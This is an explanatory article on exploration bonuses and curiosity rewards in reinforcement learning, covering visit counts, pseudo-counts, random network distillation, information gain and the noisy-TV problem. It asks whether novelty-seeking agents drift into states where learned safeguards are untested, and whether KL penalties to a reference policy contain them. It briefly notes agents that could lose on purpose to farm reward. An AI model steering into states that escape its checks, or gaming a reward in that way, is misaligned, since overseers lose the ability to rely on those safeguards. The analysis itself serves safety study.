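# Exploration bonuses and curiosity: do agents rewarded for novelty seek out untested states?

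## What is an exploration bonus, and why add one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards. Some of these programs receive an extra reward, in addition to the task reward, for reaching situations they have rarely met or cannot yet predict. Engineers call this extra reward an exploration bonus, or a curiosity reward when it depends on prediction rather than on a count of visits. They add it because a program that has never come across a task reward has nothing to learn from.

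### The vocabulary, with a maze

Suppose a maze has twenty junctions in a row, each with four doors. One door leads to the next junction, and the other three lead to dead ends that end the attempt. At the twentieth junction, the correct door leads to the goal, which is worth one point. Nothing else in the maze earns any points.

The agent is the learning program. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which in this maze is the room it is in. An action is something it can do there, such as going through one of the four doors. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. After every action the agent receives a number, the reward, which in this maze is almost always zero. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first junction to a dead end or the goal.

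*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the agent's objective as maximising the total reward it expects over the future, often with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. When nonzero rewards come only after a long sequence of actions, researchers call them delayed, and Barto notes that much of the field works on making learning efficient under those conditions.

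### Why random search fails

An untrained agent in the maze has no reason to prefer one door to another, so it picks at random. Its chance of choosing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 4²⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take nearly thirteen days on average. Five more junctions would increase that to about 36 years. Every attempt before the first success scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from its failures.

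In the maze, a single error ends the attempt. Whitehead (1991) analysed an easier setting, in which the agent can undo any move and keep moving indefinitely, but still receives reward only at the goal. He proved that a standard learning algorithm whose value estimates all start at zero performs a random walk until it first reaches the goal. If a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the space. A slight bias is enough: in Whitehead's plots, search times rise steeply almost at once when 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance go the wrong way. If each wrong door in the maze sent the agent back one junction instead of ending the attempt, three in four moves would go the wrong way, and reaching the goal would take about ten billion moves on average.

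Whitehead thought such a bias was likely in many interesting problems, and gave the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. His theorem covers only very regular state spaces, though he expected the pattern to hold more widely. Random search is adequate when the space is small. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a 1990 result of this kind by Mozer and Bachrach, and adds that harder tasks need a technique that covers the space faster.

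An exploration bonus gives the agent a small reward each time it enters a room it has not seen before. When the agent first finds the correct door at the first junction by chance, it receives this reward and has a reason to come back. Dead ends it has already visited give no further reward. An ideal agent that retraces its steps without error and tries each new door once will reach the goal within eighty attempts, at most four for each junction.

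The bonus shortens the search because the maze has only 81 rooms, including the goal, and a search that avoids repetition gets through them quickly. If every wrong door led to another maze of the same depth, there would be about a trillion endings to check. All of them would be new, so a novelty bonus would not distinguish the right one from the rest. Novelty is a good stand-in for progress only where new places tend to lie on the way to reward.

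Whitehead listed three other remedies for sparse reward: start the agent with an approximate policy based on knowledge of the task, give it a predictive model in which it can rehearse, or place it among others from whom it can learn. In one of his schemes, an outside critic watches the agent and sometimes marks a move as good or bad. Even with this occasional feedback, the search time grows at most in proportion to the size of the space. All three remedies need knowledge from a person, an earlier policy or a working model, whereas a bonus needs only the agent's own experience, which is a large part of its appeal.

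### The general form

The reward that the task pays is the extrinsic reward. The reward computed from the agent's own experience is the intrinsic reward. An agent with an exploration bonus trains on their weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + κ × intrinsic reward

The weight κ (kappa) sets how much novelty counts relative to the task reward. Suppose a first visit to a room has an intrinsic reward of 1, and the agent already knows the way to the goal. If κ is 0.1, an unvisited dead end adds only 0.1 to the agent's reward, so the agent heads for the goal. If κ is 2, the dead end is worth more than the goal, so the agent goes there first. The bonus shrinks as the room becomes familiar, so the same action in the same room can be well rewarded at first and earn almost nothing later, which seldom happens with ordinary task rewards.

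The terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from psychology, where they distinguish things people do for a reward, such as a prize or salary, from things they do for their own sake. Barto acknowledges that a formal line between the two is hard to draw, and notes that the learning algorithm treats both kinds of reward identically because it receives only a number. The algorithm therefore optimises the bonus as hard as the task reward, and if a detour yields a higher total, the agent learns to take it.

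Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether bonuses improve performance in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They gave several published bonuses to the same agent and trained each version on Atari games for 200 million frames. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very sparse rewards, the agent that relied on random actions did poorly, while the other versions regularly reached 2,500 points and one with a count-based bonus reached 5,000. But on five of the six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than random actions. On easier games they often did harm, which the researchers attributed to the bonus skewing the reward. This was a workshop paper with fairly short training runs by the standards of the time, and it left out some techniques that had mattered to the best published results. Its comparison is still fairer than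 most, because only the exploration method varied.

The idea of rewarding a machine for novelty is much older than these games. Barto traces the phrase "exploration bonus" to work by Richard Sutton in 1991. In the same year Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed an agent that learns to predict its surroundings and is rewarded whenever its prediction fails. As the predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on, which he called boredom. He soon saw that such an agent would keep returning to whatever was inherently unpredictable, so in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) he rewarded improvement in prediction instead. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly regular, the new agent's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Schmidhuber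 (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, later built a general account of curiosity on the same principle and proposed that it also explains art, science and humour.

### Undirected and directed exploration

Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divided exploration methods into undirected and directed. Undirected methods use no knowledge of what the agent has explored. The most common one, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon). Another gives every action some chance of being chosen but favours those with higher estimated value, and a "temperature" setting controls how strongly.

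Entropy bonuses also belong on this side, although they too add a term to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. An agent with an entropy bonus earns more for choosing its actions more evenly, whether it is in a room it has never seen or one it has entered many times. The bonus keeps the agent's behaviour varied but gives it no reason to go to any particular place.

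Directed exploration uses a record of the learning process, such as visit counts or prediction errors, to steer the agent towards what it has not yet learned. The exploration bonuses discussed above are directed. Agents often combine directed exploration with random actions. Nearly all the agents in the Atari comparison took ε-greedy random actions as well as receiving any bonus they had.

The early case for directed exploration was partly about safety. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, objected to random action selection because it may be a poor choice when bad experiences cause harm. The 2021 survey raises the same problem for robots, which can repeat an unsafe action many times if they choose at random. A directed agent has less reason to repeat a known mistake, but more reason to go far from familiar states, because the bonuses are there. Random actions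 usually keep an agent close to the path it already follows, so it won't get through twenty correct doors in a row, which a directed agent can learn to do quickly. The same ability that makes a bonus useful in a maze with sparse rewards can therefore take an agent to states its designers never checked.

### During training and after it

A second distinction is between exploration across training episodes and exploration within a single one. It determines whether a deployed agent has any drive to explore.

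The training procedure drives exploration across episodes. It computes the bonus after each step, adds it to the reward and adjusts the policy so that the next episodes reach new states. When training ends, designers normally freeze the policy and switch off the reward, including the bonus. An agent that needed thousands of novelty bonuses to find the goal of the maze may then walk through the twenty correct doors every time, without seeking out anything new.

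Within an episode, the trained policy itself explores. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how a policy can learn to do this. Training uses labyrinths drawn at random from a large set, and the policy receives its full history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent cannot know in advance which labyrinth it is in, so to score well on average it has to look around first, remember what it found and act on that. This behavior is stored in the policy's weights, so it continues after training without an exploration bonus.

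Such a policy can learn to explore without an intrinsic reward, because searching helps it earn the extrinsic reward for leaving the labyrinth. It should also stop searching where that no longer helps, at least in situations like those in training.

An exploration bonus can also teach an agent a habit of seeking novelty that outlasts the bonus. Suppose the designers restart the visit counts in each episode and let the policy see its history. Going to new rooms then earns the bonus in every episode and every maze, so training strengthens a general tendency to seek new rooms, which may persist after the bonus is removed. If the counts instead run over the whole of training, the bonus fades permanently and does less to reinforce this habit. If an agent keeps learning after release with the bonus still in its reward, it still has the original incentive to explore. We therefore can't predict much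 about how a system will behave in use just from knowing that it "was trained with an exploration bonus". We also need to know over what period novelty was counted, what the policy could remember, and whether learning has stopped.

### Safeguards, reference policies and the KL penalty

A learned safeguard is a protection that a system acquired from data, rather than a rule someone wrote by hand. One example is refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Others are a reward model, a network trained to score behaviour as people would, and a cost predictor, which estimates how much harm an action will do.

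An untested state is a situation that was rare or absent in the data on which designers trained and checked the agent and its safeguards. It may or may not be new to the agent. Suppose engineers trained a cost predictor on recordings from the first ten junctions of the maze. The room behind the eleventh is untested for the predictor even if the agent has passed through it a thousand times and a bonus based on the agent's own visits has fallen to zero there. A room near the entrance can be new to the agent even though the recordings cover it thoroughly. How far the two kinds of novelty coincide depends on how much the agent's experience overlaps with the data its safeguards learned from.

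Designers can also try to hold the agent near behaviour they trust. They choose a reference policy, which is a trusted or earlier model, and charge the new policy for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref in some state s it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) × ln [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, then averages these logarithms using the new policy's probabilities as weights.

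At a junction with two doors, the reference policy goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, while the new policy goes each way half the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two policies agreed, and about 1.76 if the new policy went right 90 per cent of the time. The order of the policies matters, since swapping their roles in the first case gives 0.37. If the new policy ever takes an action to which the reference assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

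The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a weight, β (beta), and subtracted from the reward. With β at 0.1, the even split between the two doors lowers the agent's reward by about 0.05 points. An agent with both an exploration bonus and a KL penalty trains on the extrinsic reward, plus κ times the novelty of where it goes, minus β times its divergence from the reference. The sizes of κ and β help determine whether the bonus or the penalty affects training more.

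Does rewarding agents for novelty lead them into the untested states where learned safeguards are weakest? If so, can a penalty for departing from a reference policy keep them out?

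## How does an agent measure that a state is new?

Whether novelty bonuses lead agents into untested states depends first on what an agent counts as new. The simplest measure counts how often the agent has visited a state. Others use prediction error, a change in the agent's beliefs or the distance from past behaviour, and can give different results for the same state. All of them compare a state with the agent's own experience, not with the data designers used to train and check the safeguards. Most of the experiments described here used video games and date from 2015 to 2023, so their scores do not reflect work from 2025 and 2026.

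### Visit counts

In the maze, the agent can keep a table with one entry for every door in every room, and add one to an entry each time it goes through that door. Strehl and Littman turned such a table into a bonus in 2008. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give the equation behind it. With κ as the weight of the bonus, it reads

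V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ × E V(s′) + κ/√N(s, a) ]

V(s) is the total reward the agent expects from state s onwards. R̂(s, a) is the average reward the agent has received for taking action a in state s. E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state, based on the transitions the agent has recorded, and γ (gamma) is a discount a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s.

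Under this measure, a choice is new if the agent has rarely made it in exactly this state. The bonus is κ after one visit, κ/10 after 100 visits, and κ/100 after 10,000. It never reaches zero, and the agent has to quadruple its visits to halve it.

The square root comes from statistics. An average of N independent samples has a typical error of σ/√N, where σ (sigma) is the spread of a single sample. Suppose a door gives one point half the time and nothing otherwise, so that σ is 0.5. The agent's estimate of the door's value is typically off by 0.5 after one try, 0.05 after 100 tries, and 0.005 after 10,000 tries. The bonus shrinks in the same proportions, so it raises the estimate for each door by an amount that tracks how wrong that estimate may be.

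The bonus also affects choices made far from the new door, because the value of each state includes the discounted value of the next. With γ at 0.99, an untried door ten steps away adds about 0.9κ to the value of heading towards it.

Strehl and Littman's method has a proven bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy after a finite amount of experience. The proof depends on how fast the bonus shrinks. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that stays below κ/N can support such a guarantee, however large κ is. After 100 visits, a κ/N bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its first value, while the typical error of the estimate has fallen only to a tenth. A run of bad luck can then make the agent permanently avoid a good action.

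A table of visit counts works only in environments with few states. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and the exact same image rarely appears twice. Nearly every count is therefore zero, so nearly every screen earns the same bonus, and the bonus can't guide the agent's exploration.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues wanted a count that treats similar screens as partly the same. They derived one from a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states the agent has visited so far. If one more visit to a state raises its probability a lot, the state must have been rare among those visited, whereas a very small change means the agent has already visited many like it.

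Call the state's probability before the sighting ρ (rho) and its probability afterwards ρ′. Suppose that a real count lay behind these numbers, with N̂ visits to the state out of n̂ visits in all. Then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′ × (N̂/ρ + 1) = N̂ + 1, and collecting the terms in N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

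The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), where ρ and ρ′ are the probabilities the model assigns to a state before and after one more visit. If a state is seen once in 99 steps and again on the next step, ρ = 1/99 and ρ′ = 2/100. The numerator is 1/99 × 98/100 = 98/9,900, and the denominator is 2/100 − 1/99 = 98/9,900. The pseudo-count is therefore 1, which matches the number of times the state was seen in the first 99 steps.

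If ρ is again 1/99 but the new sighting raises it only to 0.0102, the formula returns 101, which fits a state seen 101 times in 9,999 steps. Both states were equally probable before the new sighting, so their counts differ only because the sighting raised their probabilities by different amounts.

A state is new in this sense if seeing it still sharply raises the probability that the density model assigns to it. The bonus shrinks as these increases get smaller, and it can be small even on a first visit if the state resembles others the agent knows. What counts as a resemblance depends on the density model. Bellemare and colleagues used one that worked on the pixels of shrunken greyscale screens. With such a measure, a dangerous room that looks like a familiar safe one would get a small bonus, and a safe room in unusual colours could get a large one.

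One test of the pseudo-counts used *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, then walked upwards for 250,000, then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, grew roughly in line with real crossings and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, which were about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. An exploration bonus can often still work if the pseudo-counts rank states correctly by how often the agent has visited them.

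The best-known result came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents had scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of κ/√(N̂ + 0.01) with κ at 0.05, so a completely unfamiliar screen earned 0.5 and a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to move reliably through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The researchers had also changed how the agent learns from delayed rewards, which raised scores with and without the bonus, so not all of the score came from the bonus.

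### Counting with coin flips

Density models are awkward to use for measuring novelty. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the pseudocount formula works only if the model outputs proper probabilities, never lowers the probability of a state it has just seen, and updates exactly once per visit. The last condition rules out the usual practice of training on batches of stored data.

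An alternative method estimates a count from coin flips. The agent flips a coin each time it visits a state, scoring heads as +1 and tails as −1, and averages the scores for that state. After one visit the average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After two visits the average is equally likely to be 0 or ±1, so its expected square is 1/2. After N visits the expected square is 1/N, and its square root is the count bonus, 1/√N.

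In practice the agent draws a list of coin flips at each visit, and a neural network trains to predict the list from the state. Because the flips are random, the network minimizes its error by outputting the average of all the lists drawn for that state, and the agent estimates the visit count from the size of this output. Longer lists make the estimate less noisy. For a state very unlike its training data, the network tends to output something near zero, which would wrongly mark the state as familiar. Lobel and colleagues therefore added the output of a fixed random network, so that unseen states start with a pseudo-count of about 1.

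The experimenters checked the coin-flip estimates in a 42 × 42 grid that the agent saw only as images, while they kept the true visit counts separately. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip bonuses were close to those calculated from the true counts. A density-model method gave the same bonus to squares visited once and squares visited 25 times. But greater accuracy did not bring a higher score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the coin-flip agent, the density-model agent and a distillation agent (described below) performed about equally. The coin-flip agent did better than the distillation agent when the experimenters made the game's controls less reliable, the condition the square-root rule suits.

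### Prediction error

An agent can visit a state many times and still be unable to predict what will happen there. Prediction-error curiosity rewards failures of prediction directly. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the size of its error. A transition is new if the model predicts it wrongly, and the bonus fades as the model learns to predict it correctly. An agent that visits a room for the first time receives no bonus if the model predicted the room correctly.

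Schmidhuber's 1991 agent earned a bonus for reaching states that its model predicted badly. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, applied this principle to 14 Atari games that had been hard for earlier methods. In one game, the agent had to resurface at the right moment. The model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so the agent earned a high bonus for it and eventually learned to do it. In *Q\*bert*, the bonus lowered the score. The game's surroundings changed too sharply for the model to adapt, so almost every state earned a similar bonus, which gave the agent little guidance about where to explore.

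Predicting raw pixels is also wasteful, since much of what moves on a screen has no bearing on the agent. Pathak and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe its three parts:

- An encoder turns each screen s into a short list of numbers, the features φ(s).
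- An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives the features of the first screen and the action, and predicts the features of the second.

The encoder trains together with the inverse model, so it tends to keep information that helps identify the action, such as the agent's own position, and can drop the rest, such as a cloud drifting across the background. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.8), the bonus is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If it later predicts (0.5, 0.8) for the same transition, the bonus falls to 0.01.

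Here, a state counts as new only if it is surprising in the parts of the scene that the agent's actions influence. A hazard that the agent cannot affect and that the features don't capture earns no bonus, even the first time the agent meets it. When an outcome depends on chance, the prediction error may never fade, and the agent can keep returning to it.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) still uses prediction error but changes what is predicted. It uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. These numbers have no meaning, but they are always the same for the same screen. The predictor network is trained on the screens the agent has seen to output the same numbers as the target network. The bonus is the squared difference between the two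 outputs.

A screen is new in this sense if it differs from those the predictor has trained on, and the bonus fades as the predictor trains on more screens like it. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

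In principle, a strong enough predictor could learn to copy the target on every input, and the bonus would vanish even for places the agent had never visited. The digit experiment showed no sign of this with ordinary training methods. It is less clear how fast the bonus should fall. In the grid experiment by Lobel and colleagues, the distillation bonus followed the true counts with a lot of scatter, and it dropped faster than 1/√N for squares the agent had visited often.

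Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The predictor may have too little data (epistemic uncertainty), the outcome may depend on chance (aleatoric uncertainty), the predictor may lack the information or capacity for the task, or its training may fail to find a good solution. Experience reduces the first kind of error but not the second, and only the first is a sign of novelty. Because the target network is fixed and the predictor can have the same architecture, neither chance in the target nor lack of capacity should contribute to the error. However, the bonus depends only on the current screen, so an unfamiliar action in a familiar place earns no bonus until it leads to an unfamiliar screen.

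Burda and colleagues also let the novelty bonus continue from one game to the next. An agent normally expects no further reward after "game over", which makes it cautious. When the bonus continues, the only penalty for losing is the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. The game score still stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and start again. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* when it continued across games, and one run found 21. They also scored points, because keys open doors to new rooms.

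With score and bonus combined, Burda and colleagues compared the method with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. Most runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. The final average scores were:

| Game | Distillation bonus | No bonus | Next-screen prediction bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
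| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The distillation agent beat the average human on three games, including *Gravitar*, where the agent without a bonus did too. The distillation bonus made a large difference on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but little or no difference on *Solaris* or *Pitfall!*. The agent with the prediction bonus did badly on *Montezuma's Revenge* because it kept stepping back and forth across a room boundary, where unreliable controls made the outcome impossible to predict.

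The best single run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. Finishing the first level takes some planning, because the agent has four keys for six doors and must leave two easy doors shut to open the last two. The agents rarely did this, since the novelty behind the far doors did not outweigh the immediate points for the near ones. They were good at trying whatever was close by, including hazards, which stay rare in an agent's experience because they are hard to survive.

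### Information gain

An agent can also measure novelty by how much an observation changes its beliefs. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about a lever: that it opens a gate nine times in ten, or one time in ten. It starts by giving each a probability of one half. It pulls the lever, the gate opens, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. The information gain is the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

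0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the gate opens a second time, the information gain is about 0.07, and if it opens a third time, about 0.008. An observation is new if the agent learns something from it about how the world works, so the bonus shrinks as the agent's beliefs settle. If the agent is already sure that a coin is fair, another flip gives no information gain, even though a model predicting the flip will be wrong half the time.

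Exact information gain is usually impractical to compute for a large neural network. Bellemare and colleagues instead use what they call prediction gain, ln ρ′ − ln ρ. They prove that, under certain conditions on the underlying models, prediction gain is at least the information gain and at most 1/N̂, so counting visits is closely related to measuring what an agent has learned. In the first pseudo-count example, the prediction gain is ln(1.98), about 0.68, and 1/N̂ is 1. In the second, the prediction gain is about 0.0098 and 1/N̂ is about 0.0099.

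The same theorem exposes a weakness, because a bonus that never exceeds 1/N̂ shrinks too fast to have the guarantees of Strehl and Littman's bonus. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that an agent rewarded only for immediate information gain explores too little, at least in environments small enough to represent in a table. They cite a 2013 proof by Orseau and colleagues that an agent maximising the sum of all its future information gains behaves optimally. Such an agent will go down a corridor that teaches it little in order to reach places where it can learn more.

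### Novelty search

Novelty search scores a policy's whole behaviour, whereas the measures so far score states or transitions. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed it for evolutionary algorithms from 2008 onwards. The designer chooses a short description of what a policy did, such as where it ended up in a maze. An archive stores the descriptions of past policies that were novel enough when they appeared. A new policy's score is the average distance from its description to the nearest ones in the archive and the current population.

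If the three nearest past attempts ended 2, 3 and 4 rooms away, the new policy scores 3. The algorithm keeps the policies with high scores, makes altered copies of them and repeats. In its pure form, it ignores the extrinsic reward. A behaviour is new if nothing like it is in the archive, so scores in a region fall as the archive gains behaviours from that region. If the space of possible behaviours is unlimited, there are always new ones to find.

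What counts as new depends on how the designer describes each attempt. If the description records only where an attempt ended, two policies that reach the same room get the same novelty score, even if one of them broke everything on the way. Adding the damage to the description would make each new kind of damage count as novel. Neither description would make the algorithm favor the careful policy.

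### Outside the hardest games

An accurate novelty measure may not help the agent do its task. In a 2020 conference paper, Ali Taïga and colleagues extended their workshop comparison of exploration bonuses to 60 Atari games. They tested two kinds of pseudo-count, random network distillation and the curiosity module. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the newer distillation bonus had no advantage over the older pseudo-counts, and the curiosity module only just beat random actions.

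Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by roughly as much on others. The gains were not concentrated on the hard-exploration games, which suggests that the bonuses did not simply trade some performance on easy games for better exploration on hard ones. Methods that did well on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the rest.

Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for these results. Researchers usually tune settings such as κ on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might make agents explore too much in other games. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned two of the bonuses on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the overall conclusion stayed the same. They also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games, in case it had been too short, and found no benefit from the extra data.

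They suspect that much of the apparent progress came from better learning algorithms. The games were considered hard because an older agent failed at them with random exploration, but a stronger agent no longer did. Their distillation agent lacked the novelty reward that continues after "game over", so their experiments do not test Burda and colleagues' complete design. The experiments still show that *Montezuma's Revenge*, the source of most of the famous results, is a poor guide to what a bonus will do elsewhere.

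### Current standing

Researchers are still looking for better measures. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some bonuses may not fade when transitions are noisy, because they don't distinguish a lack of data from chance. A bonus that persists can pull the final policy away from the best solution to the task. One remedy is to shrink κ during training, but then the designer's schedule determines when exploration stops, rather than the agent's familiarity with the world.

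*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most bonuses reach the agent only after it has arrived somewhere new, so an action it has never tried carries no extra value in advance. The paper proposes adding optimism directly to the agent's value estimates, so that an untried action looks attractive before the first visit. The agent would then be drawn towards an untested state without first having to reach it by chance.

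The highest recent scores come from a method that still measures novelty by distillation error but never uses it as a reward. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game in parallel, each taking mostly random actions for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score. If several copies tie, the program picks the one whose screen has the largest distillation error. Ties are common in games with sparse rewards, so novelty usually determines where a copy restarts in those games. In a second phase, a policy trains on the best paths, starting near the end of each and working backwards.

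The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 101,972 on *Pitfall!* and 6,436 on *Venture*. The 2018 distillation agent scored 8,152, −3 and 1,859 on the same games. The agent in *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) had already averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall!* without demonstrations. The strongest bonus-trained agent in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison had reached about 14,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 16,200 on *Pitfall!*. They took these figures from the original papers without rerunning the agents.

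When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty criterion from their method, exploration on *Montezuma's Revenge* failed, so the measure did contribute to the method's success. They argue that earlier agents were held back by having to train a policy on a reward that keeps changing as states become familiar. Their comparison cannot fully establish this, because their program could restart the game from any saved position and the bonus-trained agents could not. They also specified what the program should treat as failure, such as losing a life or, in *Pitfall!*, any negative reward. A robot in the real world cannot return to a saved position, but a program that generates text can, and they suggest language models as a next use.

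The final policy in this design trains only on the game's own reward. The search goes to unfamiliar places, while the policy that comes out of it has never had a reason to prefer them. For an agent trained directly on a bonus, the choice of measure has more lasting effects:

| Measure | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Actions the agent has seldom taken in exactly this state | Any likeness between states, so in a large world nearly everything is new |
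| Pseudo-count from a density model | States whose probability still jumps after one more sighting | Differences the model does not register, such as a danger in a familiar-looking room |
| Coin-flip pseudo-count | States for which the agent has drawn few coin flips | Whether anything remains to be learned there, and differences the network does not register |
| Prediction error | Transitions the forward model gets wrong | The difference between ignorance and chance, and rare states with predictable outcomes |
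| Random network distillation | Screens unlike those the predictor has trained on | What actions do, and any danger that does not change the screen |
| Information gain | Observations that change the agent's beliefs | Long-term gains, if the bonus covers only the next step; exact values are rarely computable |
| Novelty search | Behaviours far from those in the archive | Everything the designer left out of the description, including harm |

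## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise?

An agent that earns a bonus whenever its predictions fail can get stuck watching a source of randomness, because its predictions keep failing there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a television showing static. OpenAI's announcement of random network distillation compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The agent doesn't explore other states while it watches the television, so any fix for the problem also changes which states it reaches.

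### The part of the error that never fades

As an agent gathers data, its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, but aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, does not. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard formula that splits the expected squared error into three terms:

total error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the spread of outcomes around their true average. Bias is the squared error that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over many possible training histories. Variance is how much the predictions depend on the particular data used for training. An agent should seek out high variance, because it can learn from experience there. But it observes only the sum of the three, which can be large even when the variance is tiny.

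Suppose one room in the maze has a lamp that switches on or off at every visit, and another has a machine that flips a fair coin. The agent's model estimates the probability that the lamp has changed and the probability that the coin shows heads. Each estimate is (k + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of observations so far and k is how many of them were changes or heads, so both estimates start at one half. The bonus is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a change or heads and 0 otherwise.

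The lamp changes every time, so k equals N and the error is 1/(N + 2)². For the coin, the expected error is 1/4 + N/(4(N + 2)²). The 1/4 is the noise, and the second term is the variance of the agent's estimate.

| Earlier observations | Lamp: error | Coin: expected error | Part of the coin's error that data can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.278 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.267 | 0.017 |
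| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.252 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.250 | 0.0002 |

The coin's error rises slightly at first because the initial guess of one half happens to be right, and the first few flips pull the estimate away from it. It then settles at 0.25. The lamp's bonuses total at most about 0.64, however often the agent returns. The coin's bonuses exceed that on average within three flips, and each later flip adds about 0.25. With the discount γ at 0.99, an endless run of flips is worth about 25, as much as the lifetime bonuses of 39 lamps collected at once.

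For some agents, the bonus is surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that even an agent with a perfect model then receives an average bonus equal to the entropy of the transition. A fair coin gives ln 2, or about 0.69, per flip. A television that jumps between 1,000 equally likely channels gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9, per jump, so the agent prefers the television. A source that isn't random can trap the agent in the same way if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple or information is missing.

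### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had trained curious agents in dozens of games and simulations without noticing this effect, so they built an environment to produce it. They used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, where the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received one point for reaching the goal. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach it every time.

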